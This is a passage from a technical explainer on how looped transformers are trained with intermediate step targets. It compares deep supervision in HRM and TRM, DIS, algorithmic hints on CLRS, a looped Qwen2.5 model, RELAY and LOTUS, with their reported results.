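| 5 | Kai | Leo |

The hold schedule suits a model that always runs five loops, because the last loop's output is the answer. But the same weights must turn Eve into Kai in loop 3 and leave Kai unchanged in loop 4. The state therefore has to record whether the passes are complete, or the model needs another signal, such as the loop number.

The continue schedule is simpler to execute because every loop looks up the next person. But the output after loop 5 is Leo, so someone has to know how many loops the question needs and read the answer after loop 3. The step-target models described earlier were trained without a hold target, and they moved past the answer in a ninth loop.

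Holding the final answer as the target also shifts the balance of the loss toward that answer. Kai is the target in three of the five loops, and would be the target in 14 loops if the model had 16. With equal weights, most of the loss terms would then be for the final answer, as they are under the same-answer loss. Splitting one loop's weight among all the loops that have the answer as their target could compensate for this.

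A third option is to spread the steps over the available loops. If S is the number of steps, loop t gets step

s(t) = ⌈S · t / T⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. For three passes and five loops, this gives Max, Eve, Eve, Kai, Kai. The model must now make a pass in loops 1, 2 and 4 and wait in loops 3 and 5, which is harder to do with shared weights than a regular step. The formula also works when there are too few loops. With two, the targets are Eve and Kai, so the first loop has to make two passes, and the block needs enough layers for two lookups.

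### Gradients between loops

The loss after loop 3 can also train loops 1 and 2. In ordinary training, gradients flow back through all the loops, so an error on Kai changes what the earlier loops write into the state, including parts that the reader ignores. Loop 2 can learn to store Eve in a form that loop 3 can look up, or to store a hidden shortcut to Kai beside Eve's name.

Researchers can block this path with a stop-gradient operation, written sg. It passes the state forward unchanged, but training treats the state as a fixed input:

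h(t+1) = F(sg(h(t)), p)

The loss on Kai then no longer adjusts what loop 2 passes to loop 3. It still changes the weights that every loop shares and trains the block to use whatever state it receives.

Cutting gradients also saves memory but has a drawback. *How Much Gradient Does Truncated Backprop Lose in Looped Transformers?* (2026) fine-tuned a small five-loop model with gradients through only the last few loops. Its measure of this drawback was 0.291 with gradients through one loop, 0.149 through two and 0.023 through four. Training with a loss at every loop probably depends less on these long gradient paths, since each loop is scored directly.

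### The same answer at every stage

Most research on grading intermediate loops has used the final answer as the target. In *Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer model to predict the value of an unknown linear function at a new point, given up to 40 examples. They ran 20 loops and averaged the error over about the last 15. On the five-loop relay, a similar loss would set Kai as the target for loops 3 to 5 and leave loops 1 and 2 ungraded.

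This window rewards a model for reaching the answer early and staying there, and the trained model settled on a stable prediction. It roughly matched an ordinary 12-layer transformer with twelve times as many weights. A narrow window could reduce accuracy, and a wide one could make training unstable. If training used too few loops, the prediction drifted when the model ran for more.

In 2025, a small puzzle-solving network called the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) made a related method popular under the name of deep supervision. HRM works in up to 16 stages, each containing several loops. After every stage, training compares the current answer with the correct one and updates the weights. The next stage continues from the same state, but gradients can't cross the boundary. *Random Recursive Models* (2026) writes this handover as

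h₀(j) = sg(h_last(j − 1))

where h₀(j) is the state at the start of stage j and h_last(j − 1) is the state at the end of the stage before.

Deep supervision accounts for much of HRM's success on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which a model infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) cites an ARC Prize Foundation analysis in which accuracy rose from 19 to 39 percent when HRM trained with several graded stages instead of one. The looping inside each stage added only 3.3 points. *Random Recursive Models* also describes deep supervision as an apparent main driver of performance on both ARC-AGI-1 and hard Sudoku puzzles.

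Jolicoeur-Martineau replaced HRM's two networks with a single two-layer network, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). HRM sent gradients through only the last two network applications of each stage, while TRM sends them through the last complete cycle of seven applications. On a test of extremely difficult Sudokus, TRM scored 87.4 percent with the full cycle and 56.5 percent with HRM's shorter gradient path. Sending gradients through the last four applications of a cycle didn't help. So TRM does well without gradients between its graded stages, but it needs them within a stage, where intermediate steps aren't graded.

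TRM gives every stage the same weight. *Accelerating Training Speed of Tiny Recursive Models with Curriculum Guided Adaptive Recursion* (2025) cut training time from 10.93 to 6.38 hours by both changing these weights and starting with fewer loops, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

Such a loss may make little of a model's work readable, as TRM's state also shows. The state has two parts, which Jolicoeur-Martineau calls y and z. The output head takes only y as input. In a Sudoku example, y decodes to a filled grid, while z decodes to nothing resembling a solution. The network uses z to compute improvements to y. Merging the two lowered accuracy from 87.4 to 71.9 percent, so the separation helps, but the graded output then leaves out z, which Jolicoeur-Martineau compares to a chain of thought. A supervisor who reads y after every stage sees a series of draft answers but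 not the reasons for the changes between them.

### A better answer at every stage

Asadulaev, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Reasoning in TRMs is Secretly a Policy Improvement Operator*, gave each stage of TRM a different target. Their method, Deep Improvement Supervision (DIS), grades successive stages against versions of the answer that come closer and closer to the correct one:

L = Σₛ CE(p(s), y(s)), with y(6) equal to the correct answer

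The targets are copies of the correct grid with randomly chosen cells masked or replaced. The share of damaged cells falls steadily over six stages and reaches zero at the last. The paper also mentions that targets could come from a puzzle solver that makes one edit at a time or a language model that proposes intermediate sketches.

They compared DIS with their own replications of TRM on the ARC-AGI puzzles. The figures are percentages solved within two attempts.

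| Size and number of loops | Training | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 million weights | TRM | 12.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.8 million weights | DIS | 24.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 million weights, three loops per stage | TRM | 27.1 | 0.0 |
| 7 million weights, three loops per stage | DIS | 40.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 million weights, best reported version | TRM | 40.4 | 3.3 |
| 7 million weights, best reported version | DIS | 41.3 | 6.0 |

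The gains are largest for small models and short runs. With three loops per stage, DIS uses 18 loops in total and nearly matches the standard TRM, which uses up to 336. The advantage of the best DIS model is less certain, because Jolicoeur-Martineau's original TRM scored 44.6 and 7.8 percent, higher than both the replication and DIS. The two methods also differ in more than their targets. DIS models receive the stage number as an input and always run six stages, whereas TRM trains with up to 16 stages and learns a rule for stopping early.

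Whether DIS makes each stage perform a reasoning step is a separate question, and the way it builds its targets suggests that it doesn't. Suppose the correct colour of a cell is red, and the first target masks each cell with probability one half. The model can't see which cells the target will mask. Its average loss on this cell is

½ · (−ln p(red)) + ½ · (−ln p(mask))

which is lowest when the model gives red and the mask 50 percent each. To reach that minimum, the model must already know in stage 1 that the cell is red. On average, the early targets therefore allow less confidence without assigning an easier subproblem. This makes DIS closer to a same-answer loss with lower early weights than to the relay's targets, where loop 1 only needs to find Max.

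Results on other puzzles fit this reading. On a chess puzzle about placing queens, DIS and TRM both reached 69 percent, but DIS used far fewer loops. On Sudoku, DIS matched TRM's final score but learned more slowly. Asadulaev and colleagues suggest that Sudoku may need targets designed for the task. A solver that fills in one forced cell at a time could provide them, and each target would then follow from the previous one.

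### The record of algorithmic hints

Researchers in neural algorithmic reasoning have used this stricter kind of step target for years. They train a small network to imitate a textbook algorithm, applying the same weights once per step and supplying the input again each time. The network is usually a graph neural network, in which connected points exchange information, but its repeated block works much like a looped transformer's.

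The field's standard benchmark, CLRS, appeared in 2022 and covers 30 algorithmic tasks. For every example, it provides the algorithm's intermediate states, called hints. In insertion sort, which moves one item at a time into its place among those already sorted, the hints include the current order and the positions under comparison. The usual loss adds the hints to the final result:

L = L_output + Σₜ L_hint(t)

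Separate decoders predict the hints and the output, and the standard model uses its predicted hints as input to the next step. Training typically uses problems with at most 16 items, and testing uses larger ones.

In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2023) challenged the value of these hints. People have to design hints separately for each algorithm, and a good design depends on the network, because one step of the network must be able to compute the next hint from the last. A textbook procedure may also be poorly suited to a network that can process all items at once. Their insertion-sort model without hints settled almost all of its output in the first few steps, whereas the model with hints updated its output more gradually. But even with hints, the model had trouble learning how the intermediate order related to its final output,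 which is a risk of using separate readers for the two.

Their improved model without hints kept the extra pathway that feeds intermediate predictions back into the network, but applied no loss to those predictions. On problems of 64 items, it beat the standard hint-trained model on 14 of 18 tasks. Four of those 14 were sorting tasks, where the same no-hint score was compared with the hint-trained model's score on each of four sorting algorithms. With an added loss that rewards similar states for inputs that an algorithm would treat identically, the no-hint model reached 98.7 percent on sorting.

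Hint-ReLIC, which uses hints to teach a model which parts of the input it can ignore at each step, still scored higher on 10 of the 17 tasks with figures for both methods. Overall, the 2023 evidence suggests that models trained by simply adding hint losses often did worse than a well-designed model without them, but that models using hints more carefully remained competitive.

Newer results are also mixed. *FloydNet* (2026) found that hints improved its model on six CLRS algorithms, including depth-first search and finding the longest common subsequence of two strings, but not on most others. It cautions that this result reflects the configurations tested and may not be a general weakness of hints.

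Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, trained the standard model on insertion sort and plotted its output loss and hint loss over 1,000 updates. The output loss fell quickly, while the hint loss barely moved. They then applied the output reader after every step to 64 lists of 16 numbers. After step 4, half of the lists already decoded as fully sorted, although the real algorithm finished none of them before step 14. The model mostly didn't learn to match the step targets, even though they were in the loss, and reached the answer another way. Longer training might have improved the hints, since Rodionov and Prokhorenkova used ten times as many updates.

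Mylonas and Spyropoulos then built a model in which each step must use the previous step's results. After every step, it converts the state of each item into a four-bit code for that item's role in the algorithm. Only these codes and the numbers being sorted pass to the next step. The next step therefore receives exactly what a supervisor decodes, which ordinary looped transformers don't guarantee. After training on lists of 16, the model sorted every test list of 64 and 128 correctly.

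This success depended on much built-in knowledge. The designers chose the codes, gave the model the result of each comparison between neighbours, and supplied the true state at every training step. They also had to add a target for whether the current item had reached its place. Without it, the model sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16, although every code and number had a target at each step. The information was available to the network, but the network learned to use it only when the loss included a target for it.

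*Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which models learned every hint and still failed. The researchers trained 23 models on breadth-first search, which spreads outward from a starting point, one link per step. The target after each step is the set of points reached so far. The training set had 6,000 graphs of at most 16 points. Six models reproduced every hint on every training graph, yet failed on larger graphs that were both deep and densely connected. On a graph of 1,024 points, one of the six was exact until step 16, when it began to mark points the search had not reached. By step 17 it had marked them all.

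The training targets could not have exposed this fault because almost all of the training graphs were at most five links deep. After step five, the target was nearly always the complete set, like the repeated Kai in a hold schedule, and the loss does not penalise a state that drifts towards "everything reached" on such targets. In these six models, the drift was set off by an input that gives each point's number of neighbours, when its value was higher than nearly all those in training. Setting this input to a constant, typical value repaired all six models. Training new models with 200 deeper, denser graphs added to the data also removed the fault.

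The same experiment tested the effect of cutting gradients between steps. None of 23 models failed in this way with the cut, while six of 23 failed when trained with full gradients from the same starting weights. The difference is suggestive, but it isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The cut also didn't prevent failures in other designs. When each point added up its neighbours' states instead of averaging them, 10 of 23 models failed with the cut and 15 without it. With a different rule for updating the state, all 23 failed either way.

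## A pretrained model taught to take one step per loop

The models that learned every hint and still failed were small networks trained from scratch on one algorithm. Shapiro instead applied step targets to a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. When Shapiro then stopped supervising the intermediate loops, the model kept taking one step per loop, at least on the task it had learned.

### Converting Qwen

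In the converted model, which loops the middle 12 of Qwen's 24 layers, a small added component called the bridge runs before every loop except the first. It combines the state h with the prelude's output p, in essence by computing

Wₕ · h + Wₚ · p

where Wₕ and Wₚ are matrices that training adjusts. The first loop bypasses the bridge, so before any training the converted model with one loop gives exactly the same output as the original Qwen. The general approach had a precedent, since McLeish, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Think Deeper with Retrofitted Recurrence*, had already converted pretrained models to loop in order to improve their mathematics.

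Shapiro trained two versions. The full-block version trains all the weights in the looped layers and the bridge, about 180 million in total. The adapter version freezes Qwen's weights and trains only 6 million new weights, in the bridge and in small matrices added to the looped layers.

An earlier attempt with frozen weights had failed because of two faults in the loop. The loop left out p, and it multiplied the bridge's contribution by a gate, a single number, when both the gate and the contribution started at zero. The gradient for the gate is proportional to the contribution, and the gradient for the contribution's weights is proportional to the gate, so neither could change. After Shapiro repaired the loop, a similar number of trainable weights was enough, so the earlier failure is little evidence of how many weights the method needs.

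Another fault was harder to notice. Wₚ needed a higher learning rate than the pretrained weights, and Shapiro first tried to provide it by multiplying the gradient for that part of a combined matrix by ten. The Adam optimiser changes each weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square and ε is a tiny constant. A tenfold gradient makes both m and √v ten times larger, so the factor cancels and the weight moves as before. Training gave no sign of this, because the loss fell normally. Shapiro solved the problem by making Wₚ a separate matrix with its own η, which lies outside the fraction.

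### A reader that passes a perfect executor

The main task is the relay with abstract symbols instead of names. The prompt contains a starting symbol, a number of steps, and a table of which symbol leads to which. The model runs one loop per step, and for most of training the loss compares the output after loop t with the symbol reached after t steps.

Shapiro reads each state through the coda and output head, and checked the scoring on a simulated executor that follows the table without errors. On the three-pass relay, a scoring rule that required Kai after every loop would mark this executor wrong twice, whereas Shapiro's rule gave it a perfect score.

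The main test also had as many correct final answers as correct states after the last loop, 1,506 of 1,792 in each case. Shapiro concludes that reading out the answer loses nothing, but the two counts should agree whenever the scoring is consistent, because the step target for the last loop is the final answer. Neither check rules out that the coda makes the last lookup itself.

With this reader, the full-block version learned chains of up to four steps in 6,000 training updates. It scored 100 percent on one step, 98.4 percent on two and on three, and 92.2 percent on four.

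### After the targets were gone

Shapiro then trained the model for another 1,000 updates with a loss on only the final answer, and decoded its states on new questions. In this test, the model also ran more loops than a question had steps.

| Result after outcome-only training | Full block | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| States that matched their step | 625 of 640 | 636 of 640 |
| Extra-loop states that continued the chain | 357 of 384 | 380 of 384 |
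| Extra-loop states that repeated the answer | 1 of 384 | 0 of 384 |

The 640 states probably include final answers, which were still graded in the last phase of training. Testing 64 questions at each length from one to four steps, and counting the state after every loop, would give 640 states. In that case, 256 are final answers and 384 are earlier states. Even if all 15 of the full-block version's errors were among the earlier states, 96 percent of those states would be correct.

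The extra loops are the better evidence against answer lookup. A model that had learned a shortcut from the prompt to Kai wouldn't need to compute that Kai passes to Ana, so in a fourth loop it should repeat Kai or produce something unrelated. Shapiro's model nearly always produced the next symbol in the chain, as it would if it applied the rule once more. Looping alone doesn't reliably produce this behaviour. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, models trained from the start on only the final answer eventually settled at that answer, although one of them advanced by a node in about half of cases when run for a single extra loop.

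Shapiro concludes that the block learned to "apply the rule once", but the results also fit a model that counts its loops and, in loop t, works out from scratch who is t passes from Ben. Such a model would also produce Ana in loop 4, without using Eve or Kai, the names decoded from its state in earlier loops. If the coda does the last lookup, the state could also be one step behind the decoded name in every loop, and the results from the extra loops would be the same.

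A state swap could distinguish between these explanations, because a model that recomputes from the prompt would ignore the copied name. Shapiro's evidence doesn't include such a swap, but Zhou and colleagues made one in their small models, which shows that the test is practical.

When outcome-only training began, the model already answered most questions correctly by taking one step per loop, so the new loss put little pressure on it to change. The persistence of the steps therefore shows that the method is stable once learned, but not that outcome-only training would have found it.

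The final phase may not have entirely stopped supervising the steps either. If it mixed questions of different lengths and ran one loop per step, training on the shorter questions still indirectly pushed the model to complete the early steps of longer ones by particular loops, as in the models of Zhou and colleagues. The prompt states the number of steps, so Shapiro's model could in principle process long and short questions differently, but its behaviour in extra loops suggests that it makes little use of that number while looping.

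### One and a half times the trained length

If each loop applied the rule perfectly to any state it received, the model could follow a chain of any length. Shapiro measured how far it got, taking the limit to be the length at which accuracy falls to about 71 percent. That threshold comes from treating each step as a choice among four options. A model that is right 71 percent of the time at each step gets through four steps with probability 0.71⁴, or about 25 percent, which is no better than guessing the final answer once.

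| Longest chain in training | Symbols in the table | Length at the 71 percent limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 5.75 | 1.44 |
| 6 | 16 | 9.01 | 1.50 |
| 8 | 16 | 11.61 | 1.45 |
| 12 | 24 | 17.93 | 1.49 |

The ratios are similar, including when the threshold is 60 or 80 percent, but they depend on training for long enough. The model trained on eight steps first reached only 9.75, a ratio of 1.22, and needed 2,000 more updates to reach 11.61. For six steps, three random seeds with equal training reached between 6.95 and 9.01, and two of them later finished at 9.50 and 10.00. The ratio can therefore range from about 1.2 to 1.7, so 1.5 is a typical result rather than a fixed rule. The twelve-step figure comes from a single seed.

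The model trained on twelve steps scored 97.7 percent at that length. If it made errors at the same rate in every later loop, it would score about 96 percent at 22 steps. It actually scored 85.9 percent at 16 steps, 70.3 percent at 18, 46.1 percent at 20 and 10.9 percent at 22. The later loops must therefore be much less reliable than the early ones. All the loops use the same weights and look up the same kind of entry, so something about the state the later loops receive must have changed.

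Wang and colleagues identified a likely cause when they repeated the task with their own converted Qwen model, also trained on at most eight steps. They defined reach as the length at which accuracy falls halfway from perfect to chance. With step targets alone, the model reached 1.78 times the trained length, roughly in line with Shapiro's result. Also keeping the size of each hidden vector constant from loop to loop raised the reach to 6 times. A version that had to hold the answer in any spare loops still scored 94 percent at 64 steps, eight times the trained length. So the block could learn a step that works over long chains, but step targets alone did not keep the state in a form the block could keep using.

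### Against models that don't loop

Shapiro compared both looped versions, trained on chains of up to eight steps, with three ordinary Qwen models. One wrote its intermediate steps in a scratchpad (a short chain of thought) before answering. The other two, one of which had 1.5 billion parameters, answered directly. Shapiro tested all five models on the same 1,792 questions, 128 at each length from 1 to 14 steps.

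| Model | All lengths | 11 to 14 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Looped 0.5B, full block | 84.0% | 53.1% |
| Looped 0.5B, adapter | 83.8% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary 0.5B, scratchpad | 72.1% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary 1.5B, direct answer | 36.6% | 11.3% |
| Ordinary 0.5B, direct answer | 27.7% | 11.7% |

The direct-answer models' results show that the task is hard to solve in one pass, even with three times as many parameters. The scratchpad model is a more interesting comparison because it also works through the steps. It got 127 of 128 right up to ten steps, but only 13 right at eleven steps and none at twelve or more.

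Shapiro suggests, without having tested it, that the written chain became too long for a small model to keep coherent. A simpler reason may be that the scratchpad model's output was fixed at 96 tokens, however long the question was. If each step took nine tokens, for instance, ten steps would fit but eleven would need 99 tokens. Shapiro doesn't report how many tokens a step takes, so this is a guess, but a fixed limit would explain why the collapse is so sudden.

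Writing out steps also worked poorly on problems longer than those in training in Wang and colleagues' experiments. On the box-shuffling task, a Qwen model that wrote out the full arrangement after every move was perfect at the trained length of 32 moves, but scored 35.6 percent at 64 moves and 3.1 percent at 128. Small models may have a real weakness with long written chains, although the decline here was more gradual than in Shapiro's test.

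The speed comparison is also not clear-cut. At 14 steps, the full-block model answered in 0.30 seconds and the scratchpad model in 2.28 seconds, 7.6 times as long. But the scratchpad model took about as long on one-step questions, because Shapiro had not trained the ordinary models to stop writing when they were done. The looped models had to be given the number of loops to run, because Shapiro's attempts to train a component to choose it had failed.

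The training histories also differ. The looped models were trained for 10,500 updates in stages of increasing difficulty. The ordinary models were trained for 2,000 updates. Doubling that number changed their scores very little, but they did not follow the same stages. Shapiro accepts that the comparison can't separate the effects of looping, step targets, training history and computing time.

### The missing control

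The five models don't include the most important control for testing step targets, which is a looped model trained from the same starting weights, on the same questions and for the same number of updates, but with a loss on only the final answer throughout. Without it, we can't tell how much of the looped models' success comes from grading the steps.

Wang and colleagues trained such pairs on the box-shuffling task. The table gives each run's reach as a multiple of the trained length of 16 moves. The test could measure a reach of at most 16 times that length.

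| Loss | Size of hidden vectors | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | Free to change | 1.48 |
| Step targets | Free to change | 1.81 |
| Final answer only | Kept constant | Below 1, below 4, and 8 |
| Step targets | Kept constant | 16, 16 and 16 |

The first two rows are the closest available match to Shapiro's recipe. Step targets extended the reach from about 24 moves to 29, a modest gain based on one run with them and one without. The model without step targets also reached one and a half times its trained length on this task, so that reach alone is not a sign of step targets. The last two rows show the much larger benefit, described earlier, of combining step targets with vectors of constant size.

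This comparison scores only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the outcome-only model advanced one move per loop. On Shapiro's task, Wang and colleagues didn't run a model graded only after the last loop. The closest substitute is a model graded against the final answer in every loop, which reached 1.45 times the trained length.

They also tested larger models, which Shapiro had not done. With step targets and constant vector size, the Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were each perfect at 256 moves in at least one of three runs. Their averages were only 72, 58 and 81 percent because other runs failed. A larger model can learn to take one step per loop, but it doesn't do so more reliably than a smaller one.

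The choice of starting weights can prevent a model from learning to take one step per loop. On a variant of the task in which each move rotates three items, training from the original Qwen weights gave the full reach in both runs. When Wang and colleagues started instead from a model that had already learned to solve 16 moves in a single pass, the reach was only about 1.4. They conclude that the model kept its one-pass method despite the step targets.

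### Six million weights or 180 million

The two looped versions in Shapiro's comparison differ by only five correct answers overall, but they do well at different lengths.

| Chain length | Full block | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 steps (trained) | 1,005 of 1,024 | 1,021 of 1,024 |
| 9 to 11 steps | 326 of 384 | 344 of 384 |
| 12 to 14 steps | 175 of 384 | 136 of 384 |

The adapter did slightly better on trained lengths and just beyond them, while the full-block version declined more slowly at longer lengths. Their 71 percent limits were almost identical, at 11.56 and 11.61 steps. Shapiro chose these length ranges after seeing the results and ran the adapter with only one seed, so the crossover is only suggestive.

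The overall similarity matters more. The pretrained layers may already be able to do most of what the task needs, such as finding a symbol in a list and reading the one beside it. The adapter would then only have to make the layers do this repeatedly. If so, teaching a step the pretrained model can't already perform might be much harder.

### From symbols to sentences

Shapiro also presented the task in sentences. Some described people handing over a token, as in the relay, and others described people whose contacts the model had to follow. Models trained only on symbols could barely do either. The full-block version scored 17.4 percent on the relay and 20.3 percent on the contacts, and the adapter version scored about the same.

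After training on such sentences, the full-block version scored 86.0 and 79.0 percent on chains of up to twelve steps. Its accuracy again fell on long chains, from 82.8 percent at ten steps of the relay to 32.0 percent at twelve. Further training raised the average but lowered accuracy on the longest chains, where the lowest score fell from 54.7 percent after 2,000 updates to 19.5 percent after 6,000.

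To test whether learning the symbol task first had helped, Shapiro trained two adapters with step targets on the same mixture of relay sentences and symbol questions. One had already learned the symbol task and the other started fresh. The table shows their combined scores on relay and contact questions.

| Training updates | Symbol task first | Fresh start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7% | 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 32.9% | 18.6% |
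| 2,000 | 57.1% | 22.7% |
| 3,000 | 60.3% | 41.7% |

The adapter with the earlier training was ahead throughout. At the last comparison, it also led on the contact questions, which neither adapter had trained on, answering 917 of 1,536 correctly while the other answered 617. So something it learned from symbols helped with sentences worded differently.

It is unclear how long the advantage lasts. The gap shrank from 34 to 19 points over the last 1,000 updates of the comparison. Shapiro then had to stop because the fresh adapter's score on a 64-question arithmetic test had fallen by two questions, just past a limit set in advance. The other adapter continued training alone, reached 71.5 percent and then fell back to 64.7. The experiment also compares earlier practice with no practice, so it doesn't show that step targets made the practice transfer better than an outcome-only loss would have.

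Even the sentence tasks are very different from ordinary prose, because a program generated them from templates and they contain no irrelevant sentences. Wang and colleagues scored 79 percent on sentences describing 64 object swaps after training on at most 16, but these sentences also follow a fixed pattern in which each one is a single step.

### Adding a second rule

Teaching Qwen to follow the table did not noticeably harm its general knowledge, provided it ran only one loop. Shapiro tested four full-block models on thousands of school science questions from ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, and none fell more than three percentage points behind the original Qwen, the margin set beforehand. More loops did cause harm, as an earlier version answered 155 ARC-Challenge questions correctly with one loop and 71 with eight.

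Shapiro had much more trouble teaching the model a second rule, which was to run the relay backwards and find who had the token before Kai. With the original table, this means finding Kai on the right of a line and giving the name on the left. Language models are better at going from left to right, because they learn to predict what comes after a word they have seen. The model improved in loops 2 and 3, but later loops did not learn the reverse step.

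When Shapiro printed a reversed table, so that each step was again a lookup from left to right, the model learned the task almost perfectly on its own (63 of 64 questions). Keeping the old rule as well was harder. In one run that mixed in old questions, the model solved all 64 questions on the new rule and at least 96.9 percent of the old symbol questions at every length tested, but its score on the sentence tasks fell by 5.9 points, almost twice the permitted loss. In another run, every score fell, including the score on the new rule, and the weakest score on the old symbol questions dropped from 81 to 12.5 percent.

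The adapter did no better. After only 100 updates on the new rule, it solved 2 of 64 new questions, and its accuracy on the old ones had dropped to 9.4 percent at the worst length. Removing the adapter restores the original Qwen. Shapiro proposes a separate adapter for each rule but hasn't tested this.

The same adapter had kept 636 of 640 states correct through 1,000 updates without step targets. Its one-step method was therefore stable under further training on the same task but fragile under training on another. A supervisor who relies on decoded steps would have to recheck them after any further training, even if the model had passed every earlier test.

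## Step targets taken from written reasoning

Shapiro's step targets came from a program, but for most problems people give a language model, the steps appear only as text in worked solutions. Turning this text into targets is awkward because a loop updates every position of the state at once, whereas a written step is a string of tokens of varying length.

### One line of working per loop

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Auto-regressive Chain-of-Thought through Loop-Aligned Reasoning*, train each loop to produce a whole line of working. Their method, RELAY, cuts a solution into lines and runs one loop per line. For example, one can write out a short calculation as

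3 × 2 + 6 ÷ 3 = 6 + 6 ÷ 3 = 6 + 2 = 8

Cutting at the equals signs gives the problem and three more lines, so the model runs three loops. Each of the eight input positions predicts one token. The later lines are shorter, so Yu and colleagues right-align them and pad the empty positions.

| Loop | Target text | Padding tokens before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + 6 ÷ 3 = | 2 |
| 2 | 6 + 2 = | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 |

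The loss covers the text and the last padding token before it, which teaches the model to mark where a line begins. If T is the number of loops and λ a fixed weight, the full loss is

L = L_answer + λ · (1/T) Σₜ CE(text decoded after loop t, line t)

In arithmetic, each line of working restates everything left to compute, so a state that encoded only "6 + 2 =" would be enough for the next loop. Yu and colleagues also trained the model to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. In that task, a line of working covers only ten numbers, while the list can have 100. The model has no input injection, so its state must also carry the unprocessed numbers to later loops, but the step loss doesn't measure whether it does.

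The third task was edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turn one string into another. A single three-layer model learned all three tasks, and Yu and colleagues then tested it on longer problems.

| Task | Longest in training | Longest in tests | Loops at these lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 15 operators | 25 operators | 15 and 25 |
| Edit distance | 30 letters | 40 letters | 30 and 40 |
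| Longest increasing subsequence | 100 numbers | 120 numbers | 10 and 12 |

They compared it with a looped model trained only on final answers and with an ordinary model that wrote out a chain of thought. All three were almost perfect at the trained lengths. On longer problems, both looped models did much better than the ordinary one, and the model with step targets did best. Shapiro's comparison had no looped model trained only on final answers, so this is fairly direct evidence that targets taken from text can help. But the extrapolation is modest, since the longest subsequence problems need only two more loops than those in training, and the researchers set the correct number of loops for each problem.

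### Decoded steps as training data

Yu and colleagues wanted the decoded steps mainly as training data for the ordinary model. They ran the looped model on problems longer than those in its own training data, joined the lines decoded after each loop into a written solution, and fine-tuned the ordinary model on these solutions and the original ones. The ordinary model then nearly matched the looped model on long problems and occasionally did slightly better.

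The ordinary model had now trained on problems of the same lengths as those in the test, so it had not learned to extrapolate by itself, but the result does show that the decoded solutions were good enough to learn from. When Yu and colleagues instead trained it on its own attempts at long problems, keeping only those with the right final answer, it improved only slightly.

Checking every token of the solutions to subsequence problems with 105 numbers revealed the reason. The looped model's steps were almost entirely correct. The ordinary model's steps were accurate at first but got steadily worse, although it kept putting the separators between lines in the right places. A solution can therefore have the right format and the right answer while its later steps are wrong.

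This test measures whether the decoded text is correct. Yu and colleagues did not test whether a loop uses the line decoded from the previous loop, for example by swapping states between two problems.

### Steps along positions instead of loops

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) presents LOTUS and tests it on school mathematics with pretrained models of up to 3 billion parameters. LOTUS inserts 150 extra positions between the question and the answer, divided into six blocks of 25. The first block is for the first step of the written solution, the second block is for the second step, and so on. Six blocks are enough for 99 percent of the problems.

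The whole language model serves as the recurrent block. It processes all 150 positions together for six loops, and each loop computes

h(t) = F(E + h(t−1), q)

where q is the encoded question and E is a set of learned starting vectors, one for each extra position. After the last loop, the model's own output head predicts one token of the written solution at each position. The model then writes its answer using the hidden vectors at these positions, without converting them into text. The loss is

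L = L_answer + λ · (1/N) Σᵢ Σⱼ CE(prediction at position j of block i after the last loop, token j of step i)

where N is the number of tokens in the written steps. The sums run over blocks and positions, but not over loops. On the three-pass relay, the targets for the first three blocks would be "Ben passes to Max", "Max passes to Eve" and "Eve passes to Kai", and all three would apply only after loop 6. The model could find one name per loop, find all three in loop 2 and polish the wording afterwards, or first guess Kai and then fill in the route. LOTUS therefore supervises the result of looping, not each loop.

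Early in training, the schedule does limit how many loops the model has to compute a step. Training begins with ordinary written solutions, and each epoch replaces one more step with a block and adds one more loop. When there is only one block, the first step has to be readable after a single loop. Later epochs remove this requirement, and Fan and colleagues didn't test whether the first step is still readable after one loop.

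### Accuracy and speed at 3 billion parameters

Other methods that reason in hidden vectors, such as Coconut and CODI, generate them one at a time and feed each back as the next input token. Fan and colleagues compared LOTUS with CODI combined with SIM-CoT, which trains an extra decoder to turn each vector into a written step. The table gives Llama-3.2-3B's percentage accuracy on GSM8K and its average across three other sets of mathematics problems.

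| Method | GSM8K | Other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 38.3 | 50.4 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT | 62.3 | 62.8 |
| LOTUS | 70.0 | 63.9 |
| Written chain of thought | 71.5 | 62.1 |

LOTUS scores within 1.5 points of written reasoning on GSM8K, while the older method trails written reasoning by more than nine. On the other test sets, LOTUS scores slightly higher than written reasoning overall, but slightly lower on the hardest set (16.0 against 17.0).

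The reasoning phase is 2.5 times as fast, taking 133 milliseconds instead of 339. When the training solutions use full sentences instead of bare equations, the two methods are almost equally accurate (68.1 and 68.4 percent), and LOTUS is 6.9 times as fast because the written version has far more tokens to generate. These times are for one question at a time. LOTUS reduces waiting time but not computation, since it updates 150 positions in each of six loops, or 900 updates in total. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) trained a smaller model on the same kind of problems, and a written solution and its answer took about 30 tokens. The speed advantage could shrink on a server already busy with many questions.

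### Grading during or after the loops

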